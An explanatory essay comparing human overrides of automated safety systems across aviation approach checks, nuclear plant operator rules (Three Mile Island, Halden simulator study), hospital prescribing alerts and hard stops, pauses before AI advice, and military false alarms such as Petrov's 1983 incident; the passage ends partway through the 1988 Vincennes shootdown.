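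Blajev and Curtis proposed splitting the single check into three. By 1,000 feet, the crew should have the wheels and flaps set. By 500 feet, the approach should be fully stable, though a crew who can fix the problem by 300 feet may continue. If the approach is unstable at or below 300 feet, the crew must go around immediately. The same heights would apply in cloud and in clear air, and the maximum speed would drop from 20 knots above the reference speed to 10 knots above it. The pilot who is not flying would make a call at every check, even when all was well, so that a missing call would be a sign of trouble. That pilot would also repeat any warning until the other pilot corrected the problem.

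They chose 300 feet to leave enough height to abandon the landing even in a bad case. Engines at idle can take 8 seconds to deliver the power to climb, and an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, drops 200 feet in that time. That leaves 100 feet of height, but the crew has little time to hesitate because the aircraft is only 12 seconds from the ground when it reaches the 300-foot check.

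The project's reviewers wanted airlines to try the new criteria before the Foundation adopted them. In a presentation to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, Curtis (2017) proposed requiring airlines to track their compliance through flight data and changing "shall" to "should" in its stable-approach guidance. If the looser rule takes effect, compliance may rise only because fewer approaches require a go-around. Airlines would therefore also need to check whether crews were abandoning more of the dangerous approaches.

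## Nuclear power plants and the 30-minute rule

A flight crew on an unstable approach has about a minute to decide whether to go around, and almost every crew lands anyway. Designers of nuclear power plants try not to depend on such quick decisions. When something goes wrong, automatic systems shut the reactor down and start cooling it, and in many countries the plant must then stay safe for about 30 minutes even if the operators do nothing. The main weakness is that operators may intervene when they don't need to. At Three Mile Island in 1979, they turned down emergency cooling that was working as intended, and about half of the reactor core melted.

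### Automatic shutdown and cooling

A reactor's protection system compares readings from several independent sensors with fixed limits. If enough readings are past a limit, for example two out of three, the system drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, about 6% or 7% of full power at first and around 1.5% an hour later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts falling to 45. Other equipment must carry this heat away, so emergency pumps and valves also operate automatically.

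Shutting down a healthy reactor wastes money but is rarely dangerous, so it is a good automatic response to uncertain readings. A false nose-down command on the 737 MAX, by contrast, was dangerous. KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), a German rule for reactor protection systems, calls a protective action "clearly safety-directed" if triggering it by mistake cannot prevent any other protective action. Emergency shutdown meets this definition. Under the rule, designers should avoid protective actions that don't meet it, and must justify any they need.

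### What the 30 minutes means

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond at once, whereas nuclear safety analysts calculate the course of an accident as if the operators did nothing for the first 30 minutes. In their terms, they "take no credit" for operators during that time. The operators may still act, but the plant's safety must not depend on it.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that the 30-minute figure is not based on a systematic analysis of operators' response times, which would give a different answer for each event and plant. The reasoning behind the rule is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. The rule requires designers to provide equipment large enough to cope without operators' help,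 such as a tank that holds enough cooling water.

In an invented example, an alarm sounds at minute 0. Analysts estimate that the crew will need 18 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan a response, then 6 minutes to carry it out. Under the British guide, analysts normally can't count the response as starting before minute 30, so they count it as ending at minute 36. If the plant can wait until minute 45, the action passes with 9 minutes to spare. If the crew needed 34 minutes to diagnose and plan, the response would start at minute 34, because 30 minutes is only a minimum. If the plant could wait only 25 minutes, the designers would have to automate the action or make a special case for leaving it to people.

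National and international rules differ in when timing starts and how they treat exceptions. The table includes the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and of WENRA, an association of western European regulators, as ONR quotes them.

| | Period without necessary operator action | Earlier action |
|---|---|---|
| UK | About 30 minutes from when the control room gets an indication | Existing plants must justify it case by case |
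| WENRA | 30 minutes from the initiating event | Plants must justify it, document it and practise it in a full simulator |
| Germany | 30 minutes | Allowed for some very rare events |
| IAEA | "Sufficiently long"; guidance suggests 30 minutes in the control room and 60 elsewhere in the plant | The design must automate actions that have to be prompt |
| United States | No single figure | Plants calculate and validate the time for each action |

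In the United States, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) helped designers decide which actions they could leave to operators and which they had to automate. It used simple timing requirements with conservative margins, according to the General Electric paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. Its current successor, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how plants should calculate, validate and track the time each action needs.

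The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, spent years considering whether to require more automation. Its *Item B-17* dates from 1978, when existing plants relied on operators to respond to some faults. At some plants, operators had to switch the source of emergency cooling water by hand before a storage tank ran empty. NRC staff assumed automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 demands and stressed operators once in 100. Even so, they estimated that automating more actions would prevent only about one core melt in 2.6 million years of reactor operation, at a cost of $72 million across 143 plants. They warned that the ratio of benefit to cost could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and completed risk studies.

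Some newer reactors allow much longer than the usual 30 minutes. Westinghouse claims that its AP1000 can stay safe for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action or mains power, using gravity-fed water and natural circulation instead of powered pumps. The crew has less reason to hurry, but the extra time protects the reactor only if they don't disable the cooling.

### The time-reliability curve

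No one derived the 30 minutes from data on operators, but a well-known estimate suggests that half an hour is about long enough. It comes from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC, usually called THERP after its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The handbook includes a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a certain time. The curve has a cautious version for initial screening and a nominal version for more detailed work.

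| Minutes available for diagnosis | Probability of failure, screening | Probability of failure, nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes on the nominal curve, every extra 10 minutes cuts the risk of failure by a factor of ten. The next tenfold reduction takes another 30 minutes.

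Suppose a crew must close a valve within 30 minutes of an alarm, and closing it takes 5 minutes. That leaves 25 minutes for diagnosis, which gives a failure probability of about 0.003. If the plant requires an independent check that takes 10 minutes, only 15 minutes remain and the probability rises to about 0.03. The check would have to prevent wrong actions in nearly 3% of cases to make up for the time it uses.

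Swain and Guttmann had very few records of crews diagnosing real accidents, so they relied largely on expert judgement. Their estimates are rough and are given as round powers of ten. The handbook attaches an uncertainty factor of 10 to the nominal figure of 0.001 at 30 minutes, so the true probability could plausibly lie between 0.0001 and 0.01.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

The best-known test of such estimates, the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, took place in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. The NRC published the overall results in 2014. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each worked through four simulated accidents without knowing in advance which accidents they would face. Separate teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how often crews would fail.

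Two of the accidents involved a burst tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Radioactive water then leaks into the steam side, and the crew must find and isolate the damaged generator. In the other two, the steam generators lost their water supply. If the crew cannot restore it, they must cool the core by "bleed and feed", releasing hot water from the reactor through relief valves while pumping in cold water. Each type of accident had a simple and a complex version.

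| Task | Complication | Crews that failed to do it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | None | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | Broken steam pipe and missing radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes | Indicator wrongly showed "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes | Indicator correctly showed "open" | 0 of 7 |
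| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators dry out | None | 0 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators dry out | Two of three water-level readings wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed within 25 minutes of dryout | The seven late crews from the row above | 0 of 7 |

The relief-valve task shows the limits of a curve that depends only on time. Both groups had five minutes, so the curve would give them the same chance of failure, but every crew in one group failed and every crew in the other succeeded because of a difference in a single indicator. Crews who saw "closed" had little reason to check other instruments for a leak, because their procedure sent them straight to the next step.

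The water-level readings caused similar trouble. Under the procedure, crews were to start bleed and feed when the level in two steam generators fell below 12%, but two of the three gauges had stuck above that figure, so they never showed this condition. Only one crew recognised the false readings and acted before the generators were dry. Two others started in time because of high reactor pressure, which they had caused themselves. In one of the late crews, the operators suspected the gauges were wrong, but their supervisor disagreed.

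Most of the crews showed no sign of time pressure over this decision. They were busy trying to restore the water supply by a method that the procedure recommended but the researchers had made impossible. They recovered later, after the readings had become suspiciously flat. The slowest crew began bleed and feed 24 minutes after dryout, one minute before the limit. That limit was an average estimate of when core damage would start, and the simulator did not model core damage accurately, so that crew might have had less time in a real plant.

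Caution could also slow crews down. When one crew had trouble with a coolant pump during the complex tube rupture, they held a five-minute meeting about it without mentioning another valve they could have used. They took over 16 minutes to lower the reactor's pressure, compared with an average of just under 6.

### Do these results refute the curve?

The nominal curve gives a failure probability of about 0.003 when 25 minutes are available. Half of the crews missed a limit of about that length in the complex tube rupture. But the curve covers only diagnosis, while the limit also covered the steps needed to isolate the generator. Each crew had three people, at least three fewer than it would have had at the home plant, and some of the limits were based on trainers' expectations rather than on when damage would occur. All 14 crews eventually isolated the right generator. The researchers had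 also designed the complex accidents to produce failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often crews fail in general.

The easy tasks can't confirm the curve either. If all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, examined predictions from ASEP, a simplified form of THERP that also uses a time-reliability curve. One team gave a failure probability of 0.025 for the relief-valve task that all seven crews failed. If that were right and the crews were independent, the chance of seven failures would be about 1 in 160 billion. The team had left out the curve because it assumed that crews following a procedure no longer needed to diagnose anything. For the accident without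 feedwater, an estimate that did include diagnosis seems to have been too high. It gave a probability of 0.312 for the late start of bleed and feed, where no crew failed. The evidence for this second error is weaker, since all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time at that rate.

Other methods did no better overall. The NRC found that estimates for the same task differed widely between methods, and that no method's estimates were consistently cautious or consistently optimistic. All seven crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed recovered, although most analysts had assumed that missing it would make a crew more likely to miss the second. A first mistake doesn't have to lead to another if the plant allows enough time for new evidence to appear, which is a good argument for a long grace period.

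*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up study in the training simulator of an American plant. Liao and colleagues report that all four crews failed a task after the reactor's coolant pumps lost their cooling, and three of the four failed a task when a tube burst after a loss of feedwater. In a tube rupture without complications, all three crews whose results were available succeeded. Four crews are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the pattern is the same as at Halden.

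Routine training could supply far more data. The NRC's SACADA database collects crews' results from simulator training, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has built a similar system called HuREX. More data would help most with ordinary tasks, and less with misleading instruments if trainers rarely simulate them. At the Halden crews' home plant, operators practised the tube-rupture procedure twice a year but bleed and feed only every six years, and normally with working level gauges.

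Digital control rooms may not solve the problem of misleading readings, because operators still have to call up the extra information a screen can hold and have time to think about it. The crews in the Halden study were used to conventional panels, so the researchers first trained them on the simulator's computer screens. Three of the late crews read only the current water levels and never displayed the trends, which might have revealed the fault. Two other late crews displayed the trends but were too absorbed in the procedure to react.

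### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within about 8 seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open.

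About two minutes later, low pressure triggered the emergency pumps, which began forcing water into the reactor. Within three more minutes, the operators had shut off one pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other. They believed the reactor had too much water because the level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally contains both water and steam. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control.

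The level gauge was working, but it no longer showed how much water covered the core. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor's pipes began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators had readings of a high level and falling pressure, which together pointed to a leak, but they also had more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes.

No one blocked the leak until over two hours later, when a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a backup valve. By then the core was badly damaged. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

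Reducing the flow was a false override. The operators did it because they were following a rule from their training in a situation it did not fit, not because they generally distrusted machines. Lack of time may explain the first decision, but not why the mistake lasted for two hours.

These operators were not unusually careless. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back emergency cooling because the pressurizer level was rising. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which had been running at low power, was unharmed. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send out clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the Three Mile Island accident. Decades later, the seven Halden crews with the false "closed" indicator made much the same mistake, at least for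 the first five minutes.

### Rules for turning off the cooling

Before the accident, emergency procedures usually required operators to identify what had happened and then follow the instructions for that event. A crew that misidentified the event would follow the wrong instructions. After the accident, US plants adopted symptom-based procedures, which begin with conditions that operators can measure, such as whether heat is leaving the reactor and how far the coolant is from boiling. Operators can use these procedures to protect the core before they know the cause.

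The new procedures also set conditions for stopping emergency cooling. Operators at Westinghouse plants, for example, may stop it only when the coolant is safely below boiling point, the steam generators can remove heat, the reactor's pressure is stable or rising, and the pressurizer contains enough water. The operators at Three Mile Island relied mainly on the pressurizer's water level. Plants also added instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling and the actual position of relief valves.

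At Halden, all 14 crews stopped emergency injection in the simple tube rupture. The task had no time limit, and the NRC rated it the easiest of the tube-rupture tasks because crews had practised it well and the procedure described it clearly. Much the same override that ruined Three Mile Island was therefore routine for crews who knew when to use it. But symptoms can also mislead, as the stuck level gauges showed.

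A stricter solution is to prevent operators from turning off the cooling. ONR says operators should be able to start a safety system but not to negate its correct action. During the 30 minutes, they should not be able to disable or reduce a working system while the protection signal that requires it is still present. KTA allows plants to include a manual way to interrupt protective actions only in justified exceptional cases. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's pressure stayed low after the pumps started, so such a lock would probably have kept them running.

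However, a protection signal can be false. Pumping water into a healthy reactor for too long can fill the pressurizer and force water out through the relief valves, so the operators had some reason to fear this. WENRA's standards require that the protection system not prevent operators from taking correct actions. A simple lock cannot fully satisfy both principles, because it would have to distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. The case for locking is strongest when an unnecessary safety action does little harm for half an hour, and designers can size the pumps and tanks to make that more likely.

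### Accidents that cannot wait

Sometimes a crew must act well before 30 minutes have passed. If the automatic shutdown itself fails, they have to trigger it by hand. A published example for a Westinghouse reactor gives them 79 seconds before the pressure becomes too high. It uses the Human Cognitive Reliability method, which Hannaman and colleagues developed in 1984. The method compares the time available, T, with the median time that crews need, M. For a well-practised response, the probability of being too late is

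P = exp(−[(T/M − 0.7) ÷ 0.407]<sup>1.2</sup>)

The example starts with a median of 25 seconds and adds 28% for stress, giving 32 seconds and a failure probability of about 0.3%. If the median were 40 seconds, the probability would be about 2%, nearly seven times as high. An analyst who misjudges the median by a few seconds can therefore get a very different probability. The formula also does not account for crews who respond in time but do the wrong thing.

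For actions this urgent, ONR expects unmistakable alarms, written instructions with simple steps, feedback that shows whether the action worked, and regular training that emphasises the decision. Some jobs meet these conditions easily. A crane driver who sees a problem with a load needs far less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already paying attention and the right response is always to stop. Plant owners who want operators to act early for commercial reasons must show that this cannot undo a safety system's actions.

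In the United States, the NRC may review the effects on operators when a plant replaces an automatic action with a manual one. Its most detailed criteria for manual actions are in NUREG-1852 (2007), a guide for plants that rely on them during a fire. Under the guide, an action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, with the staff on hand and the equipment, instruments and communications that would still work in the fire. It is reliable only if there is also spare time to allow for differences between crews and for conditions that a rehearsal can't reproduce, such as smoke.

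Plants show feasibility partly through a demonstration, which under the guide should include at least one randomly chosen, established crew. A demonstration can rule out an impossible plan, but one crew's success is weak evidence about the other crews, so the spare time matters more. In the complex tube rupture at Halden, half of the crews were late, so a test with one random crew would have had an even chance of passing.

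## Hospital prescribing alerts and other forced pauses

Hospital doctors get automatic warnings throughout the day, often halfway through another task, and can dismiss most of them with a click. Nuclear designers, by contrast, try to give a crew half an hour before safety depends on anything the crew does. Prescribing software may also stop a person's action, whereas in a control room a person may stop the automatic system's action. An override in prescribing is therefore a clinician's decision to go ahead despite a warning, and it is a false override if the warning was right.

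### From a warning to a block

When a clinician signs an order for a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and against the usual dose. If the order breaks a rule, a window interrupts the order. The clinician can dismiss a soft stop, sometimes after picking a reason from a list, but needs outside permission to get past a hard stop. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, also describes a "nearly hard stop", which a clinician can get past only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

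*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderate evidence that prescribing software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it reduces injuries from drugs. Most of the underlying studies had no control group, so other changes in the hospitals could explain part of the improvement.

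### How many overrides are justified?

Clinicians override most warnings. AHRQ reports override rates of 46% to 96% across studies. The unreviewed preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a combined average of 79.8% across studies of drug-drug interaction warnings.

The reviews are much less informative about how many of these overrides were mistakes. The justified share ranged from 29% to 100% in the studies AHRQ covered, and the unjustified share ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the preprint. Figures from individual hospitals are easier to interpret because they show which warnings clinicians were rejecting.

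| Warnings | Share overridden | Share of reviewed overrides that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug warnings at a 793-bed teaching hospital, over three years | 73% | About 60% |
| Five types of warning in six intensive care units in Boston, 2016–17 | 88.5% | 82% |
| Kidney-related dose warnings at a Boston hospital, 2017–18 | 100% | 90.5% |

In the teaching hospital, clinicians followed about 27 of every 100 warnings, rejected 44 with good reason and rejected 29 that they should have followed. The hospital with the highest override rate also had the highest share of justified overrides. Three sets of warnings are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would fit clinicians mostly reacting to poor warnings, so a high override rate is weak evidence of carelessness.

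In the intensive care units, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 unjustified overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 justified ones. In 52 of the 56 cases, however, the reviewers could say only that the drug might have caused the injury. They also judged each override afterwards, using the patient's records and a set of criteria, which is easier than deciding during a ward round.

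How often overrides are justified depends greatly on the kind of warning. At the teaching hospital, 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings were justified, but only 2% of overrides of suggestions to substitute a drug because of the patient's kidneys. In Boston, 90.5% of overrides of kidney-related dose warnings were justified, according to the trade publication EHRIntelligence. Warnings on the same subject can be good or bad depending on the rules behind them. The Boston intensive care units had switched from the hospital's own carefully adjusted software to a commercial product in 2015, and warnings had increased about fivefold. Unlike the old software, the new product warned about potassium and magnesium supplements, and most of these warnings were clinically unimportant. It also warned about two blood thinners being prescribed together when a doctor was switching from one to the other.

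Clinicians under the most time pressure don't necessarily override alerts most often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Family and internal medicine clinicians overrode 52% of the alerts, but emergency clinicians overrode only 3 of 75. This fits the prediction that hurried people defer to automated advice, but a simpler explanation is that emergency clinicians may have had more patients who were new to the drugs and could easily take something else. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had used such painkillers before and only 4% when the patient had not.

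### Alert fatigue

People who keep getting pointless warnings may stop reading them. In a review of earlier reviews, Ray (2026) defines alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant.

In the research that AHRQ reviewed, the share of warnings that are relevant (the positive predictive value) ranges from 8% to 83%, with most results between 20% and 40%. Among the Boston kidney warnings, 12.5% of those recommending a different dose were appropriate. If that share held for all 37,100 of them, about 4,600 were worth acting on. A doctor who dismissed every warning unread would be right seven times out of eight but would miss all the ones worth acting on.

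Reading each warning carefully would prevent those misses but take time from other patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor gets 100 such warnings a day and spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 50 minutes, nearly 44 of them spent on warnings that don't matter. Few doctors have that time, and once they are used to dismissing warnings, it is hard to stop when an important one appears.

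This explanation is plausible, but AHRQ rated the evidence that these systems cause a high degree of alert fatigue as very low. One reason is that researchers lack an agreed measure. Ray found the criteria for identifying fatigue poorly defined, and researchers can't tell from an override rate whether a doctor was tired or had read the warning and found it wrong. Clinicians overrode 40% of painkiller warnings in both 2020 and 2024, so they did not obviously tire of those warnings. Newton (2026), who studied alert fatigue in hospital doctors, recommends asking clinicians about their experience as well as collecting objective measures, because fatigue has different causes that need different remedies.

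The most promising remedy is to give fewer and better warnings. One study in AHRQ's review compared two commercial products on the same patients. The one that used more of each patient's record gave 93% fewer warnings and was better at detecting real problems. In two other studies, hospitals removed or changed inappropriate allergy warnings for penicillin and related antibiotics. Prescribing became safer and severe allergic reactions did not increase, though AHRQ considered the allergy evidence very weak.

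### A block that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

The other remedy is to make an important warning harder to dismiss. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in 2010. They chose a drug combination they were confident was dangerous: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

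The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups. Nearly all were resident physicians. Clinicians in the first group who ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, saw a message that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, they could get past the alert only by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia or by telephoning the pharmacist. Clinicians in the second group got the hospitals' usual safeguard, a telephone call from the pharmacist.

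The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. Across 194 alerts, that difference means clinicians dropped about 85 more orders, at least for 10 minutes. The block clearly succeeded in changing what doctors did, although they still got past it in over 40% of cases.

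But four patients in the first group did not get a drug they needed on time. Two waited for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial ended after six months instead of the planned seven.

Penn Medicine says the hospitals' ethics board at first rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave other patients with only the pharmacist's call. The board then allowed the trial on condition that someone monitor it for harm, and this monitoring revealed the delays among patients whose doctors had the block.

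Accounts differ on how serious the delays were. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying the block "actually hurt people". In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital was most concerned about the patients who waited for the antibiotic, which is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought going without it was riskier for them than taking both drugs.

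Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5%. Assuming a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the block did more good than harm only if more than about 1 in 21 of the extra orders it stopped would have caused a serious bleed. The trial's main measure couldn't settle this, because it recorded what clinicians ordered and not what happened to patients. If a doctor abandoned an order for a drug that the patient urgently needed, that would have counted as a desirable response.

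Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians got distracted in the middle of an order and never called the pharmacist. If so, the block itself accounted for little of the lost time. Under the block, an order couldn't go ahead until someone phoned for approval, and no one was responsible for noticing when the call hadn't been made. A reminder after an hour might have prevented most of the harm. After the trial, the two hospitals relied on the older arrangement, in which the order prompts the pharmacist to call. This arrangement stops fewer dangerous orders, but it doesn't depend on a busy doctor remembering to call.

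A gentler block may not have worked at all. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a warning about combining warfarin with common painkillers. Clinicians had to answer it before they could continue. AHRQ's review reports that soft stops for drugs unsafe with warfarin were not effective, so having to respond evidently did not make clinicians reconsider the order.

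### Pauses before AI advice

Designers of AI tools have tried a different kind of pause, which they call a cognitive forcing function, meant to make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI writing tools, traces the idea to practices in medicine and aviation such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

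*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested versions of an AI decision aid that made users decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's advice or request it. These pauses significantly reduced overreliance compared with the more usual approach of showing the advice with an explanation. This matters for high-stakes systems because a pause gives people a chance to form their own view, while explanations take time to read and can make wrong advice more persuasive.

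Users disliked the designs that worked best. The 2021 experiment found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. According to the 2026 study, the most effective pauses often seem frustrating or cumbersome to users. A company that chose its interface based on customer satisfaction would tend to remove the pauses that worked. People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited most from the pauses.

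A pause that reduced overreliance by making people suspicious of all advice would also lead them to reject more good advice. It is also uncertain how well the benefits hold under a deadline. The 2021 experiment did not establish how much forcing to use or when. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine puzzles, deciding first took longer and did not clearly improve accuracy under time pressure, even though participants could keep working after the timer ran out. An external deadline, such as a patient getting worse, would not allow that extra time. The pathologists who relied more on AI advice during a 10-second countdown would have had almost no time for a pause.

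### Which decisions deserve a pause?

A pause is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm done by the delay. Let p be the share of interrupted actions that are wrong, c the share of those that the pause leads people to correct, H the harm from a wrong action and D the harm from delaying a right one. Ignoring the time that the pause takes from other work, it does more good than harm if

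p × c × H > (1 − p) × D

Suppose that 12.5% of the interrupted orders are wrong, as with the Boston dose warnings, and that people correct half of them. For the pauses to prevent more harm than they cause, a wrong order must do more than 14 times as much harm as a delay. If 80% of the interrupted orders were wrong, it would need to do only more than half as much harm as a delay. Accuracy also matters because people who have met many pointless pauses probably correct fewer mistakes when a pause is useful.

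The best candidates for hard stops are therefore actions that are often wrong, do grave harm when they are, and can wait. Strom reserved hard stops for cases with no alternative, such as a prescription of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Acne treatment can wait for a telephone call. AHRQ's review includes a cancer study in which a hard stop required doctors to test patients for hepatitis B before chemotherapy. The hard stop was associated with a screening rate of 99.3%, compared with 40.2% without it, and with fewer severe flare-ups of liver disease. Doctors could get past the block by ordering a test that the patient needed anyway, so their next step was clear.

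Prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic met only some of these conditions. The combination was dangerous, but some patients needed both drugs, and some of them urgently. About 300 patients a year at the two Philadelphia hospitals still received both after the trial, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The software could recognise only one such reason, the prevention of one type of pneumonia. The others had to be handled by telephone.

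Pausing on every item is hardest to justify when someone has a long list of prescriptions or recommended military targets to get through. Most of the added time goes to items that were never in doubt. Designers can save time by adding pauses only for the most dangerous or least certain items, but errors they did not foresee will then go through without one.

Decision support can help in emergency care, where time is shortest. In one study in AHRQ's review, drug injuries in an emergency department fell from 7.1% to 3.4% when the system was on. But the study tested the system as a whole, so it provides little evidence about forced delays. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, who worried that AI tools would interrupt their work and disrupt team coordination. The interviews recorded what clinicians expected and didn't test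 any particular pause.

Hou and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that people are less likely to follow AI advice blindly when they have more time to consider it, but that in emergencies they often disregard tools they find slow or cumbersome. In one simulated cardiac emergency, paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. Crews may therefore be more likely to complete a short, well-practised check in an emergency than to follow an unfamiliar prompt to stop and reflect.

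## Three military alarms: 1983, 1988 and 2003

Officers who are warned of an attack can rarely undo a mistake, whereas a doctor who wrongly dismisses a prescribing alert can sometimes correct it the next day. The officers may kill innocent people by firing or lose their own by waiting. In 1983, a Soviet officer rejected a false warning of American nuclear missiles. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although their equipment was tracking it accurately. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their software reported incoming missiles. Always trusting the machine would have been wrong in 1983 and 2003, but distrusting it would not have helped in 1988.

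### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and a screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile. The system then reported four more. American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive.

Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds.

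Petrov explained his decision in interviews with The Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, he did not fully trust it, and no other source had confirmed the launches. According to the Post, he decided in about five minutes. He told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but that any delay took time away from the country's leaders.

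Petrov made a good point about the number of missiles. Five would have been an odd way to start a nuclear war, whereas one recurring fault could easily produce five false reports. The later reports added little to the first because they all came from the same system. But Petrov was guessing at American plans, and he said afterwards that he had never been certain.

If Petrov had reported an attack, his report alone would not have launched anything. The military command above him would have assessed the warning, ground radars could have checked for the missiles once they came over the horizon, and the political leadership would have had to order any retaliation. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. But Russia has an interest in saying so, and tensions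 were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov stopped the false alarm at an early stage, and nobody can know whether the later checks would have stopped it too.

The details come largely from Petrov himself. The incident became public only in the 1990s, when his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, described it. Votintsev could confirm the false alarm but not what Petrov had been thinking. Petrov gave his interviews 15 to 30 years after the event, knowing that he had been right, and he stressed different reasons for his decision at different times. He said his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook during the alarm, so even a complete Soviet file might contain little about how he decided.

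### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military jets. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and could guide missiles to them, but Captain Will Rogers decided whether to fire. He had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. The aircraft was heading for his ship and didn't answer radio warnings, and his crew had identified it as an F-14 fighter. He ordered the crew to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

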